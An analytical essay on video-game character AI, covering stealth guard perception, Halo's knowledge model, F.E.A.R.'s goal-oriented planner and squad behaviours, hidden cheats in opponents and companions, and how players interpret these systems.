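Players can't see a detection value unless the game shows it. The trade site Game Developer quotes Paul Neurath, founder of the studio behind Thief, as saying the team didn't fully understand at first that players needed to see how visible they were. The stealth system still wasn't working after a year and a half of development. The finished game has a gem at the bottom of the screen that shows how brightly the player is lit.

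Many later games also show the guard's detection value on a meter. If the meter displays the same number that the guard's program uses, it is accurate, and a player can learn to read it in minutes. Shadow Tactics, which the player watches from above, draws the guard's cone of vision on the ground and gradually fills it with yellow. The guard spots the player when the yellow reaches her.

Mark of the Ninja goes further by drawing the guards' vision cones, marking the ninja as either lit or in shadow, and showing how far a noise will carry before the player makes it. According to PC Gamer's *The five rules of stealth game design*, the guards never change their behavior without a signal of how aware they are. Because players can see so much of this information, the game hardly needs a gradual detection value, and guards detect the ninja almost at once. Hiding such information suits horror. GMTK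 argues that Alien: Isolation would be much less frightening if players could see exactly where the alien was looking.

### Four requirements that pull against each other

In *Modeling Perception and Awareness in Tom Clancy's Splinter Cell Blacklist*, Walsh says that a perception model needs fairness, consistency, good feedback and intelligence. A rule that improves one of these can make another worse.

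GMTK quotes Walsh as saying that what matters is what the player thinks a guard should be able to see or hear, not what he could see or hear in a realistic simulation. Blacklist halves the hearing of any guard who is off the screen, because it feels unfair to be heard by somebody you can't see. Whether a footstep at a given distance alerts a guard can therefore depend on where the player has pointed the camera, which is inconsistent and unlike human hearing. This probably doesn't bother players because they rarely notice when a guard they can't see fails to react.

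Bungie's fairness guideline for Halo was that enemies shouldn't see anything the player couldn't see in their place. *They're Random, Baby!* allows exceptions if players can recognize an enemy's special ability and easily predict its limits.

Making guards intelligent can also conflict with giving players clear feedback. The abstract of Walsh's *Modeling AI Perception and Awareness in Splinter Cell* (2014) says that players now expect more than a vision cone and a hearing radius. They want guards to react to a wide range of events as a person would, but they also need clear feedback to understand what a guard is doing. A real guard who thought he had glimpsed an intruder might keep quiet and creep around behind her. The castle guard asks "Who's there?" out loud, which alerts the intruder but lets the player know he suspects something.

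The conflict grows as guards notice more. Besides sight and hearing, Blacklist models environmental awareness and what Walsh calls social or contextual awareness. Other games have examples of what these terms cover. Guards in many stealth games react to changes in their surroundings, such as an open door or a dead body. In Thief, guards could tell one another what they had noticed, within limits that stopped the alarm from spreading through the whole building. In Hitman 2, where the player wears disguises, the characters who can see through them are much less perceptive when the player is facing away. All of this makes guards seem smarter, but it also gives the player more possible explanations when a guard suddenly turns around, and she may never find out that the cause was a door she left open ten minutes ago.

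### The pause that Bungie took out

In early versions of Halo, enemies paused briefly between seeing the player and recognizing her as an enemy. Bungie meant this to be fair, since it let her get in the first shot, or back away if she had wandered into more trouble than she could handle. But playtesters assumed the pause was a bug, and according to *They're Random, Baby!*, they all said it made the enemies look dumb. Bungie removed it from every character.

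The talk's explanation is that players look for any excuse to stop believing in the characters and see flaws even where there are none. That seems a little unfair to the testers, who saw an alien soldier look straight at an armed opponent and do nothing. The program was still counting down to recognition, but no movement or sound showed this, so the countdown was the kind of hidden state that Bungie was trying to get rid of elsewhere.

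The castle guard can take eight seconds to recognize someone, far longer than any "short pause," but in the meantime he turns his head, calls out and comes closer. Thompson notes that characters in Splinter Cell similarly walk over to investigate a "disturbance," as if they hadn't quite seen the player. A double take or a puzzled grunt might have fixed Halo's pause too.

The pause returned in Halo 3, six years after the first Halo, this time in the snipers of the Jackals, another alien species in the series. These snipers had been one of the most frustrating parts of Halo 2. In *Teaming Up with Halo's AI*, a post on a Halo fan site, Wu (2007) noted the irony that the snipers had regained the pause testers once called dumb and were now far more enjoyable to fight. This is one fan's opinion, and Halo 3 changed many other things, but it is easy to see why the same delay would work better there.

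The most likely reason is that an ordinary enemy hesitates close enough for the player to see, while she may not know a distant sniper is there until he fires. His hesitation can't look stupid to her if she never sees it, but it still gives her extra time to take cover.

Leaving out the pause also affects the two enemies differently. An ordinary soldier who reacts at once just seems alert, but a sniper who does so can hit a player before she can respond. Adding a pause makes a nearby soldier easy to beat, and Bungie's testers tended to assume that easy enemies were stupid. A distant sniper is still dangerous with a pause. In Walsh's terms, the pause made both enemies fairer, but it made only the soldier look less intelligent.

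### What the guard knows

A guard needs some record of the player, or he will forget her as soon as she is out of sight. Butcher and Griesemer report that Bungie discarded the idea of letting every character use the game's complete and accurate information. Each character in Halo instead used its own record of what it had perceived, which also guided its gaze and decisions. Bungie called this an individual knowledge model. It covered only nearby or especially important objects, and the slides add that it could "be fooled." According to *They're Random, Baby!*, information went from the senses into memory, and the program then analyzed the space and the situation before the decision code chose an action.

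Isla explains that each character in Halo 2 had an entry for every possible target. The entry, which Bungie called a "prop," stored such things as where the target was and which way it was facing. The program updated it only with what the character could perceive, so the entry could be wrong and the character could, in Isla's words, "believe things that are not true."

Suppose an Elite sees the player duck behind the left end of a long wall, and she then crawls unseen to the right end. His record of her position is still the left end, so he moves to a spot with a clear view of it and finds nobody there. His movements can be predicted from where he last saw her rather than from where she is. If the program had used her real position, he would have headed for the right end, and crawling there unseen would not have helped her.

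What the guard does next depends on how much effort the programmers put into searching. Isla's *Dude, where's my Warthog?* lists the options from simplest to most elaborate. In the simplest, a character looks around and shrugs, or shouts "Where'd he go?!" even though the program still has the player's location. Better versions follow a scripted routine or check hiding places, and the most elaborate use a model of what the player is likely to do. Each step up requires the character to perceive and remember more. Halo 2 deliberately kept its searches simple, but each character's record of a target included whether a search had failed, so he could give up on one enemy and still look for another.

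In Prima Games' *An interview with Damian Isla of Bungie*, Isla says the Halo series was built partly on the idea that characters have limited knowledge and can make mistakes. For Halo 3, the team worked on how characters in a group could share what they knew and talk about it in a way players would understand.

A player behind the wall who says "he thinks I'm still on the left" is correct in a limited sense. The Elite has a stored position for her, which came from his senses, may be false, and determines where he goes. The knowledge model in Halo 2 could represent only possible targets, players, vehicles and dead bodies. It didn't record that one object was next to another, and it made almost no use of how a target had been moving. Dill points out that guessing where an unseen opponent has gone is much harder for a program than checking a line of sight. If the player supposes that the Elite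 expects her to sneak around the other end, she is wrong, because his program has no way to store that expectation.

The castle guard stores even less information, only a single location. A noise or a glimpse of the player can overwrite it, and his program does not record whether he is looking for an intruder or a fallen bottle.

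## What did the soldiers in F.E.A.R. do, and what did players think they did?

In 2005 Monolith Productions released F.E.A.R., a first-person shooter about a ghostly girl and an army of cloned soldiers. Each soldier keeps records of the enemies, noises and hiding places he has detected, whereas the castle guard stores one location. Players and critics admired the soldiers for years. Eleven years after release, Kotaku Australia called F.E.A.R. one of the smartest shooters ever made, and a critic in Vice's *shooters never matched fears legendary ai* remembered soldiers who flanked, flushed the player out with grenades and kept up suppressing fire.

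Jeff Orkin, who designed the soldiers' AI, published enough about it for anyone to check such descriptions against the program. The list of actions in Orkin's *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* (2004) includes flushing out a target with a grenade and laying down suppressing fire, but not flanking.

### How a soldier chooses a plan

A programmer wrote each of the castle guard's transitions by hand. Monolith's earlier spy game No One Lives Forever 2 worked similarly, with a separate state machine for each goal. Orkin's *Three States and a Plan* (2006) explains that only the state machine for working at a desk recorded that a character was sitting down, so a character shot at his desk would complete his task, get to his feet and tuck the chair under the desk before he collapsed.

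For F.E.A.R., Orkin used goal-oriented action planning, which *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* (Orkin, 2003) defined as a technique that lets characters decide both what to do and how to do it. The developers supply goals and actions, and a program called the planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the most important goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the character can perform it, and effects, which hold afterward. Each action also has a numerical weight, and the planner picks the sequence with the lowest total.

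In Orkin's example, Alma, the ghostly girl, is hungry. Ordering a pizza has a planning cost of 2 and requires a phone number, while baking a pie has a planning cost of 8 and requires a recipe. If she has both the phone number and the recipe, the planner chooses the pizza. If she has only the recipe, she bakes the pie, and if she has neither, no plan exists and she stays hungry. Orkin adds that if pizza also required money, the plan might have to begin with a drive to the bank. If that drive had a planning cost of 7, the total for pizza would be 9, and Alma would bake the pie.

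A soldier who has spotted the player gets the goal of killing her, which the planner represents as the condition "target is dead." Two of his actions have that effect, an ordinary attack and an attack from cover, which also requires him to be at a cover position. Orkin wanted the soldiers to look intelligent by preferring cover, so he gave the ordinary attack a cost of 5 and left the other actions at 1.

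The planner works backward from the goal with A*, an algorithm that games mostly use to find routes across a map. For each unfinished plan, it adds the cost so far to the number of conditions the plan still has to meet, then continues with the plan that has the lowest sum:

| Plan so far | Cost | Unmet conditions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Attack from cover | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Go to cover, then attack from cover | 2 | 0 | 2 |

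The attack from cover starts with the lower cost, so the planner extends it first. Adding the walk to cover completes the plan at a total cost of 2, compared with 5 for the ordinary attack. If every action had cost 1, the planner would have chosen the ordinary attack, at a total cost of 1, and the soldier would have fired from wherever he stood.

The planner can also combine actions in ways that no programmer specified. Attacking requires a loaded gun, and reloading loads it, so a soldier with an empty gun reloads before attacking, even though no rule covers that situation. Each character is limited to its own set of actions. When Orkin gave a rat the soldier's goals of patrolling and killing the enemy, the rat went on patrol because the planner found no way for it to kill anyone.

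### The soldier at the blocked door

In Orkin's favorite demonstration, a soldier sees the player in an office and runs in to hit her. She slams the door and holds it shut with her body.

| What the player sees | What the program does |
|---|---|
| He runs toward her | Goal: kill the enemy. Plan: go to the target, then attack |
| He kicks the door | The closed door breaks his route, so getting through it becomes the goal. Plan: kick the door |
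| He leaves the door and runs around the office | The kick fails, and the program records that the door is impassable. Killing the enemy becomes the goal again, and the new route avoids the door |
| He dives through the window and hits her | A short extra plan gets him through the window, and then he attacks |

The player can fairly say that the soldier wanted to reach her, learned that the door was blocked and looked for another way in. His record of the blocked door came from his own failed kick, and it determines where he goes next. The record can also be false, like the stored positions in Halo 2. If she let go of the door while he was running around the office, he would still go for the window unless some other code cleared the record.

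While the soldier was kicking the door, his plan contained only the kick. He had not kept the window in reserve, as the player might think. The program made several short plans, each only after the last had failed, and together they look like one long, stubborn scheme.

The characters' plans were usually short. For *Game AI Planning Analytics*, Jacopin (2014) modified the game's published code to record every plan during about 3 hours and 45 minutes of play. The log contained 6,679 plans with 9,781 actions, or about one and a half actions per plan. These figures cover every character that used the planner, including rats, one of which kept planning long after the player had left its tunnel. Over a third of all plans consisted of walking to a spot and using an object there. Jacopin also found no clear relation between an action's cost and how often characters used it. The costs may still have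 had an effect, since they matter only when a character has more than one way to achieve the same goal.

Players also had little time to notice how short a soldier's plans were. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 6.2*, cites an estimate from Orkin's slides that an enemy lived for 12.23 seconds. If the player kept making a soldier's cover useless, he would start to look indecisive, but he would probably die before the player noticed.

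The planner sometimes surprised its developers. Soldiers near a grenade ran away or crouched, as Monolith intended, but soldiers at a safe distance turned their heads to watch it land, which nobody had designed. Escaping was not a valid action so far from the blast, so the planner chose another action for dealing with disturbances, which was to look at them. Monolith had meant that action for strange noises. A player who thinks the soldier is keeping an eye on the grenade is right, in that the program has registered the grenade and turned his head because of it. But she is mistaken if she thinks he is judging whether to run, because the program has already ruled that out.

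### Four things a squad can do

The planner handles one soldier at a time. A separate part of the program periodically regroups the soldiers into squads based on how close together they are. Orkin lists four squad behaviors, and each squad carries out at most one at a time.

In the squad behavior called Get to Cover, one soldier lays down suppressing fire to keep the player's head down while every squad member without good cover moves to some. Advance Cover works the same way, but the soldiers move to cover closer to the player. In Orderly Advance, the squad walks in single file, with each soldier covering the one in front and the last facing backward. In Search, the squad splits into pairs who cover each other as they go through the rooms of an area.

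Get to Cover can start only if the squad program finds one soldier to shoot and at least one other who has lost his cover and has somewhere better to go. Each soldier already has a list of possible positions nearby, which one of his sensors refreshes three times a second. The squad program picks a position from that list instead of searching the map itself, makes sure no one else gets the same one, and sends out the orders.

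An order becomes a goal that competes with the soldier's other goals. If the player throws a grenade at the position the soldier is heading for, fleeing can take priority over the order. The soldier then runs somewhere unexpected, and the squad behavior fails.

Orkin gives flanking, coordinated strikes, retreats and bringing in reinforcements as examples of complex squad behaviors, but admits that F.E.A.R. "did not have any complex squad behaviors at all."

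### How a run for cover turns into a flanking attack

To flank someone is to attack from the side, usually while somebody else keeps them busy in front. Soldiers in F.E.A.R. could seem to do this, as in this invented example based on Orkin's explanation. Two soldiers, Cole and Reed, are firing from behind crates at one end of a warehouse, and the player is behind a desk at the other.

The player shoots at Cole and makes his cover unsafe. Get to Cover can now start, because Cole needs a new position and Reed can provide the suppressing fire. The only good position on Cole's list is a pillar to the right of the player's desk. A solid wall blocks the straight route, so the route-finding program sends him out of a back door, along a corridor and in through a side entrance. Reed keeps firing. The player ducks, loses sight of Cole, and a few seconds later is shot from the right.

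She concludes that Reed pinned her down so that Cole could get around her. She is right that Reed was covering Cole's move, because the squad program gave him that role. But Cole went to the pillar because it was the only good cover he had, and he went the long way because of the wall. Without the wall, he would have run straight across the open floor in front of her, which a soldier trying to flank her would avoid.

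A pincer attack, in which enemies close in from both sides, happens in much the same way. Suppose a third soldier, Shaw, joins the squad, and there is good cover closer to the player on both sides of the room. When Advance Cover starts, Reed fires while Cole and Shaw move up to different positions. Because shelves block the middle of the warehouse, one goes around to the left and the other to the right. Orkin says apparent retreats emerge similarly.

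The rooms contribute a lot to this. A cover position counts as valid only while the player is within a set distance of it, so a soldier changing cover tends to end up near the player. Monolith's level designers also had to fill each space with furniture, windows and, in Orkin's words, "multiple entries for flanking." They expected the soldiers to come in from the side, even though the soldiers had no plan to flank anyone.

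Monolith itself used "flank" loosely. Orkin's 2004 paper says that squads "suppress and flank," and the GDC Vault abstract of his talk, *Three States and a Plan*, says that a soldier who finds a door shut may "flank through an alternate entrance." Before the release, Monolith's staff promised in GameSpot's *F.E.A.R. Designer Diary #2* that enemies would flank the player and support one another. Some players had therefore read about the flanking before they saw it, so their reports are weaker evidence of what the behavior alone suggests. The claim that the soldiers flank is true if the word only means arriving from the side, but most players would take it to mean doing so on purpose.

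### What the soldiers shout

During development, players missed much of what the soldiers did. Craig Hubbard of Monolith told Rock Paper Shotgun's *Dark Signal* that the team therefore made the soldiers announce what they were doing. The motto in Orkin's *Combat Dialogue in FEAR* is "If the AI didn't say it, it didn't happen."

In *Voices of F.E.A.R*, Hanusa (2019) transcribed the soldiers' lines and counted roughly 300 to 400, compared with about 75 to 100 per character in Deus Ex, BioShock Infinite and Splinter Cell: Blacklist. Many of the lines name particular places or describe what the player is doing. Monolith could write such specific lines because most of the game takes place in offices and warehouses, where the same lines can be reused, and because the soldiers are clones who can all share one voice.

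Where possible, Monolith turned these barks into conversations. A soldier who is hit waits for someone to ask how he is and then answers, instead of crying out. This makes the soldiers sound as if they are listening to one another, but the programmers attached the lines by hand to various places in the code, separately from the planner. Getting them right took a lot of trial and error. Orkin mentions, for example, a soldier asking a comrade "What's your status?" just after an explosion has torn off the comrade's limbs.

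Some of the soldiers' lines accurately report what is happening in the program. Wardrip-Fruin, who wrote about how Tale-Spin hid its reasoning, thought F.E.A.R. had solved that problem. When he played it, he knew the soldiers had lost track of him because one asked "Do you see him?" and another told the first to be quiet. If he hid well enough, he heard them receive orders to search the area and, eventually, to return to their posts. GameSpot's diary includes other examples, such as "He's rushing!" and "We've got two men down!"

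Another line in the diary is "He's trying to flank!", which soldiers shout when the game detects the player flanking. The line reports where she is going and also attributes an intention to her. Orkin describes recognizing a player's plans as something to work on after F.E.A.R., so the program most likely triggered the line from her position or movement alone. If so, the line attributed a plan to her on the same sort of evidence that she had for thinking the soldiers were flanking.

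The orders that soldiers shout to one another are more misleading. Orkin quotes a player on an internet forum who was impressed that the soldiers gave each other orders and "actually DO what they're told!" The soldiers' movements did match the shouted orders, but the squad program had already decided on the movement and sent a silent order before the game chose something for a soldier to shout. The soldiers would have moved in exactly the same way with the sound files deleted. Players can therefore use the shouts to predict accurately what the squad is about to do, but the shouts give them a false idea of what causes it.

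A soldier who stays where he is under fire looks stupid, even if he has no better option. Monolith gave him the line "I've got nowhere to go!" to show that he needs to move but isn't aware of a better position. If the program plays the line only when it has looked for new cover and found none, the line accurately signals that the search failed. The room may still contain cover, because soldiers can use only the positions that designers have marked. A soldier could shout the line while standing next to a filing cabinet that would shield him.

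Of the soldiers' lines, the call for help has the least actual behavior behind it. When a soldier is the last survivor of his squad, he says some version of "I need reinforcements," but Monolith built no way for him to get any. The player continues through the level, meets more soldiers, and assumes they are the ones he called, though she would have met them even if she had shot him before he could speak. She can correctly learn from the line that nobody else is left in his squad, but she infers the reinforcements herself. Monolith encouraged that inference by saying in its diary that pinned soldiers might "call for backup," which was literally true.

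Orkin gathered from reviews and forums that players mostly remembered the squads, while other developers remembered the planner. This is only his impression of what people chose to write, but it fits another of his observations. He was a bit discouraged that many players said the soldiers reminded them of the marines in Half-Life, a game from 1998. According to Thompson, in *History of AI in Games*, Half-Life used a finite state machine, so those players can't have been responding to the planner itself.

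### Do the soldiers really work together?

People who learn that the flanking and the shouted orders are illusions sometimes conclude that the teamwork is too. Thompson writes that no two soldiers "know each other exists" and that when one fires while another moves to the player's side, they act "entirely independently." Lancaster University's *F.E.A.R* (2020) mentions the program that manages the squads, but still calls the cooperation an illusion and the soldiers "blissfully unaware of their squad-mates."

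This is partly true. The planner's conditions describe only the soldier and his current target. In an early prototype, Orkin's team tried conditions about several characters, such as Bob being at one position and Joe at another, but the planner became too slow. A soldier in the finished game therefore can't form the plan "I'll keep her busy while Joe goes around." Thompson is also right that the soldiers can't hear one another's lines. In a comment on Wardrip-Fruin's article, Orkin described the chatter as an effect layered on top of "a centralized squad controller."

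But that controller coordinates them. Reed provides suppressing fire because Cole has to move, and Get to Cover wouldn't start without someone to do the shooting. The controller also keeps two soldiers from running to the same pillar and monitors whether they carry out their orders. If a dispatcher sends taxis to different addresses, it would be odd to say that they move independently just because the drivers don't know one another.

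Even "unaware" seems too strong a word for the individual soldier. He can follow someone or get out of the way, which would be hard without some information about where other characters are. According to Monolith's diary, he also avoids taking cover where a squadmate has died. The diary was advertising, but this claim is specific and the behavior is easy to program.

The intentional stance therefore works well for a single soldier, as long as the player doesn't credit him with long plans. It works for the squad only when her explanation stays within the four behaviors. Suppose she hears someone shout at Cole to move up, sees him leave his crate under covering fire, and throws a grenade at the pillar he is running toward. He turns and flees. "He disobeyed an order to save his own skin" describes what the program did well, because Cole dropped an order when his goal of escaping danger outranked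 it, although it wasn't the order she heard. But "They were trying to get around me" is false, because neither Cole's planner nor the squad program had a goal of reaching her flank.

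## Where do games fake what characters know, and what happens when players find out?

The soldiers in F.E.A.R. act on what their own sensors have recorded, so a player who misjudges their plans can still be right about what they have seen. In other games, players can also be wrong about what characters have seen. An opponent may act on information that its scouts never gathered. A guard may ignore someone standing in front of him because the program doesn't let him see them, and a pedestrian may have no destination until the player starts to follow him. Designers have practical reasons for these tricks, but many of the tricks depend on players not finding out.

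### Opponents with secret information

In the strategy game Kohan 2, the player and the program explore a map, look for resources and fight each other. Dill describes two cheats that he and his colleagues hid in the game. About every 30 seconds, the program had a random chance of sending explorers to an area where it already had a record of something worth finding. It also tracked the enemy's approximate strength in each area, but not the positions of individual units.

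Suppose the player gathers a large army in a valley that no enemy scout has visited. When the program evaluates an attack on the valley, it looks up the estimate and sends a force big enough to have a chance. The player wrongly concludes that her opponent scouted the valley without her noticing or made a shrewd guess, but she would be right to expect future attacks to match her strength.

Dill's reasons for cheating are that good guesses about unseen opponents are hard to program and that players forgive their own wrong guesses more readily than the program's. A player who loses after guessing wrong blames bad luck and starts another game, but one who wins easily because the program guessed wrong decides that the program is stupid.

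The first Warcraft created enemy soldiers just out of the player's sight. She would assume that they had marched from a base where the enemy had saved money, put up buildings and recruited troops. The program also tracked how close her defenses were to collapse, but only to determine when to stop attacking, whereas a real enemy would have continued.

Opponents can also act as if they know less than they do. UnGeek's *How Naughty Dog made enemies smarter in The Last of Us 2* (2020) quotes Anthony Newman, the game's co-director, as saying that enemies sometimes "probably have a pretty good idea" of where the player is, but the developers slow them down so that she can escape. The player may think the enemies have lost track of her.

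### Companions whom enemies can't see

In the first The Last of Us, a girl named Ellie accompanies Joel, the player's character, past armed men and people infected by a fungus. In *Ellie*, a chapter about programming her, Dyckhoff writes that the team needed players to love her company. According to Kill Screen's *How Ellie's pathfinding made you love her*, a report on a talk he gave, Ellie used to wander off, pick fights and get grabbed, so the player had to keep stopping to save her. The team made her stay near Joel. But a companion who follows the player will sometimes run out in front of a guard, and the player gets caught for the companion's mistake. Late in development, the team decided that enemies wouldn't notice Ellie when she ran ahead.

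The trick affects the guards' behavior more than Ellie's. They react when they see Joel but ignore Ellie when she runs through the same spot, so a player who has learned what guards can see watches them break that rule. GamingBolt's *The Last of Us Part 2's Friendly and Enemy AI* (2019) says that of the game's few flaws, people still brought up its AI most often, especially the companions who ran around in plain view of oblivious enemies.

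The team also had to make Ellie fight worse, because once she had a gun, she killed so many enemies that the game became too easy. Kill Screen reports that they lowered her rate of fire, made her shoot at nonexistent enemies when she was off screen, and added an animation in which she looked indecisive. A player who hears the shots will think Ellie is in a fight, and a player who sees her hesitate will think she can't decide what to do, although the animation is there to handicap her.

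For the sequel, Naughty Dog wanted companions who could really hide. In an interview relayed by GamingBolt, lead game designer Emilia Schatz said this had been impossible on the PlayStation 3. Newman, quoted in Palumbo's *The Last of Us Part II Companion and Enemy AI*, said it was still difficult because a companion who hangs far back will never be seen but leaves the player feeling lonely. Both developers were speaking before the game came out, so their remarks show what they wanted to fix but not how well they did it.

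Newman also said that companions in most of the studio's earlier games did "fake damage," meaning their bullets hurt enemies much less than the player's did. In the sequel, a companion's bullets do as much damage as the player's whenever the player sees them hit someone. A player who sees her companion Dina hit an enemy a couple of times can work out that one more shot will kill him. Fake damage is a practical problem even if no player ever feels deceived, because players can't plan around companions whose actions don't have the effects they seem to have.

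The soldiers who accompany the player in Ghost Recon Wildlands, a 2017 game about fighting a drug cartel, cheat much more. Game Developer explains that a program called Overlord identifies the enemies within about 100 meters of the player and keeps her three squadmates out of their sight, so the squad seems to sneak skillfully. Even in plain view, the squadmates are invisible to enemies as long as nobody has spotted the player, unless they are moving on her orders.

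The player can also mark up to three enemies for the squad to shoot on her command. The squadmates only pretend to fire, and the program kills the targets directly. The developers call this the Magic Shot. It sometimes works around corners, but if a target is inside a bunker with no possible line of sight, the squadmate says he can't get the shot. What he says reflects a real check, but the marksmanship players see is fake. If the player goes down on an awkward rooftop, a squadmate may teleport there to revive her.

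The developers wanted players to feel in control, and Game Developer adds that players have little tolerance for companions who fail. This explains the exception for movement orders, because if an enemy spots a squadmate whom the player sent forward, the mistake was the player's own.

### Giving characters a purpose and a past

Halo's designers found that players would assume the aliens had a purpose. *They're Random, Baby!* describes players as "naively confident in your AI programmer." Players who find aliens near the power switch of a tractor beam assume that the aliens know they are supposed to protect it, until something proves that they are just standing around. The designers admit that they "mostly faked" this knowledge, but they wanted players to keep believing in it because that made the aliens feel like opponents and not just obstacles.

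This is easy to fake because an alien who stands beside a switch and shoots anyone who approaches behaves just like one guarding it. The difference would show only if the switch moved, or if the player lured him away and he had to choose between chasing her and going back, and a designer can avoid both situations.

Pedestrians in a game city are harder to fake because a player can follow any of them for as long as she likes. Sunshine-Hill and Badler (2010) explain in *Perceptually Realistic Behavior through Alibi Generation* that games usually saved computing power by deleting pedestrians who were out of view and having the visible ones turn at random at each corner. The crowd looks fine, but a player who follows one pedestrian soon sees that he has no destination.

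In this method, designers first describe a full simulation in which everyone travels between homes, shops and offices by the shortest route. The program works out in advance how many people would be on each stretch of street and how likely each trip would be. During the game, it creates pedestrians in those numbers but without destinations. If the player follows or blocks a pedestrian, the program gives that pedestrian an "alibi," a starting point and a destination that fit everything the player has seen him do.

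For example, suppose half the people walking east along a street are going home, 30 percent to a grocery store and 20 percent to an office. The player has seen a man turn left at the corner, which leads to the homes and the office but not to the store.

| Destination | Chance before the turn | Chance after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 50% | 71% |
| Grocery store | 30% | 0% |
| Office | 20% | 29% |

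The turn rules out the store, and the other two chances keep their ratio of five to two. The program picks a destination at random with these chances. In general, the probability of a trip from *i* to *j*, given that someone is on a stretch of street *s*, is

P(*i*, *j* | *s*) = P(*i*, *j*, *s*) / P(*s*)

Storing this probability for every trip and street would take too much memory, so the program uses a sampling method that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two trips. In a test city with 20,000 inhabitants and about 400 destinations, choosing an alibi took about nine milliseconds. Sunshine-Hill and Badler argue that a player would have to analyze hundreds or thousands of pedestrians to detect the trick. They reached this conclusion by comparing probabilities and didn't test it on players.

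Watch Dogs: Legion, in which the player can recruit almost anyone she meets in a future London, applied the idea to whole lives. Thompson (2020), in *How Watch Dogs*, quotes Martin Walsh, the game's technology director for gameplay and AI, who credits a talk by Sunshine-Hill. If the player ignores a passerby, that character disappears once the player is far enough away. In GameRevolution's *How the Watch Dogs Legion NPC system actually works*, Joel Burgess, the game's world director, explains that when the player scans someone with her phone, the program generates details such as a name and a job. If she saves that person to her contacts, it fills in the rest of their life. Ubisoft (2021) calls this system Census and says it keeps each profile consistent with itself and with the character's role in the world.

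From then on, much of the life story is true. Walsh told Thompson that if a profile says a man meets his mother for brunch, he will go and meet her, and a player who knows his schedule can intercept him on the way. If the player kills a woman's husband, the woman will spend their usual dinner time mourning him. So players can usually predict what these characters will do from their profiles. They are wrong only about the characters' past, since the woman had no husband or dinners with him until the player took an interest in her.

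### Players investigate an alien

Alien: Isolation, a 2014 horror game, shows what players do when they start to suspect a trick. The player is trapped on a space station with an alien she can't kill. Švelch's *Should the Monster Play Fair?* describes the two programs that control the alien. One moves its body and reacts to what its simulated senses pick up. The other, called the Director, measures how threatened the player has been. If the threat stays low for too long, the Director gives the alien her approximate location. The alien then goes to that area and hunts for her.

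The game's lead AI programmer explained this publicly in July 2016, almost two years after release. Švelch studied discussions on three forums from the release date until October 2017, and coded the 42 posts most relevant to how players understood and judged the alien. He found two attitudes, though he stresses that the same person could express both. Experientialists cared about what facing the alien felt like, and often compared it to the 1979 film. They accepted tricks, and some thought too much theorizing would ruin the game. Simulationists treated the alien as an animal with fixed abilities, and wanted consistent rules so they could learn to beat it.

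Simulationists complained mainly that the alien was psychic, that it teleported, and that an invisible tether kept it near the player. They were partly right about the first, since the Director does tell the alien roughly where the player is. They were also partly right about the tether, because people who modified the game found variables that limit how far the alien wanders from the player. But the developers say that it teleports only twice, to appear in scripted scenes. Players who saw it vanish from their motion tracker and then attack from behind had underestimated its speed and overestimated the tracker's range.

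Simulationists objected that the alien should have to find the player with its own senses, though they didn't call it unfair for being stronger and faster. One post compared the game to hide-and-seek with someone who already knows where you are. Simulationists thought of the alien as separate from the rest of the game, so the Director's help looked like collusion. Experientialists replied that monsters aren't supposed to be fair. Others pointed to hints in the films that the alien is telepathic or follows pheromones, which would make the location tips part of the story.

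The alien also seems to learn, since it may start checking lockers if the player keeps hiding in them, but the program only unlocks behaviors as the game goes on. Nobody in Švelch's material criticized this, and he suggests that's because learning fits the films and leaves the alien independent. Another likely reason is that most players didn't know the learning was fake, in which case their silence doesn't show that they would have approved.

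The forty-two posts come from people who chose to argue about the alien, so we can't tell from them how common either attitude is. They do show that players can detect a hidden program from its effects. About a week after release, one poster wrote that something must be sending the alien toward the player from time to time, because otherwise she would meet it much less often. Few others took up the idea.

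Some players tried to remove the steering. The most popular modification, Unpredictable Alien, let the alien roam farther from the player. Simulationists praised its more natural behavior, but the modification seemed to break other parts of the game, and one user found the alien "too unpredictable."

### Players who are told

*Changes of User Experience in an Adaptive Game* (Foffano and Thue, 2019) tested what happens when players learn that a hidden program is adjusting the game. Twenty-eight students played Mario Kart Wii, a racing game that gives better power-ups to drivers who are behind. After a practice session, each student raced once trying to stay last and once trying to come first. Half learned before these races that the game had an "AI manager" that adjusted it to the player's ability. The rest learned this only after racing and answering questions about how much control they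 had felt.

The men's confidence that they could plan and achieve what they wanted in the game averaged 3.93 on a five-point scale without the information and 4.28 with it. The women's averaged 4.14 without it and 3.33 with it. Both groups' sense that their actions affected the game barely changed. In interviews, seven men and two women said they would use what they had learned in future races, while one woman said she now felt she had less control. Foffano and Thue suspect that the men saw the manager as something to exploit and that the women felt it was judging them.

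This is weak evidence. After the researchers excluded two men who already knew about the manager, 26 people remained in four groups, so a few unusual answers could have produced the difference. The analysis still included five people in the informed group who had also known beforehand. The researchers ran no statistical tests and warned against generalizing. The study gives some reason to suspect that disclosure can change how players see their own success, but it can't establish which players it affects or how.

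### Accusing an honest program

Players also see cheating that isn't there. In an account published by CATAN (2009), Klaus Teuber, the inventor of the board game Catan, described the reaction to a computer version released in December 2008. He had spent more than six months on its computer opponents. The program didn't manipulate the dice, and the opponents treated the human the same as one another when they traded or placed the robber, a piece that blocks a player's resources.

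Many players lost, and some accused the game of cheating. One wrote that the dice were "anything but random" and that it was antisocial to write a program nobody could beat. Teuber promised that the dice were fair and the opponents were just playing well. The player answered, "Do you actually believe the crap you are writing me?" Others preferred an earlier version with much weaker opponents. Teuber concluded that people who keep losing to a computer doubt the program before they doubt their own skill, and that a normal opponent should be weak enough for an occasional player to beat.

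In Designer Notes' *GD Column 7* (2009), Soren Johnson, who worked on the Civilization strategy games, describes the same problem in Puzzle Quest. The player and a computer opponent take turns matching colored pieces, and new pieces fall in to replace them. About 2 percent of the time, three new pieces in a column match and score again. Over 100 such chances, the opponent has an 87 percent probability of getting at least one free match. Many players were sure the game was cheating, even though its developers repeatedly denied it. Johnson suggests that the developers cheat in the player's favor, by letting only the human get lucky matches, and compensate by openly giving the opponent better equipment.

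Something similar happened in Civilization III. The computer-controlled nations treated human and computer rivals alike, and sold technology to poor neighbors for whatever they could pay, as a sensible human would. This kept the nations at about the same level, and players decided that they had formed a cartel against the human. For Civilization IV, the developers deliberately made the nations worse at trading with one another. In both games, and in Catan, players were wrong about the program but couldn't check, and the developers' assurances didn't settle the matter.

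### What have players agreed to?

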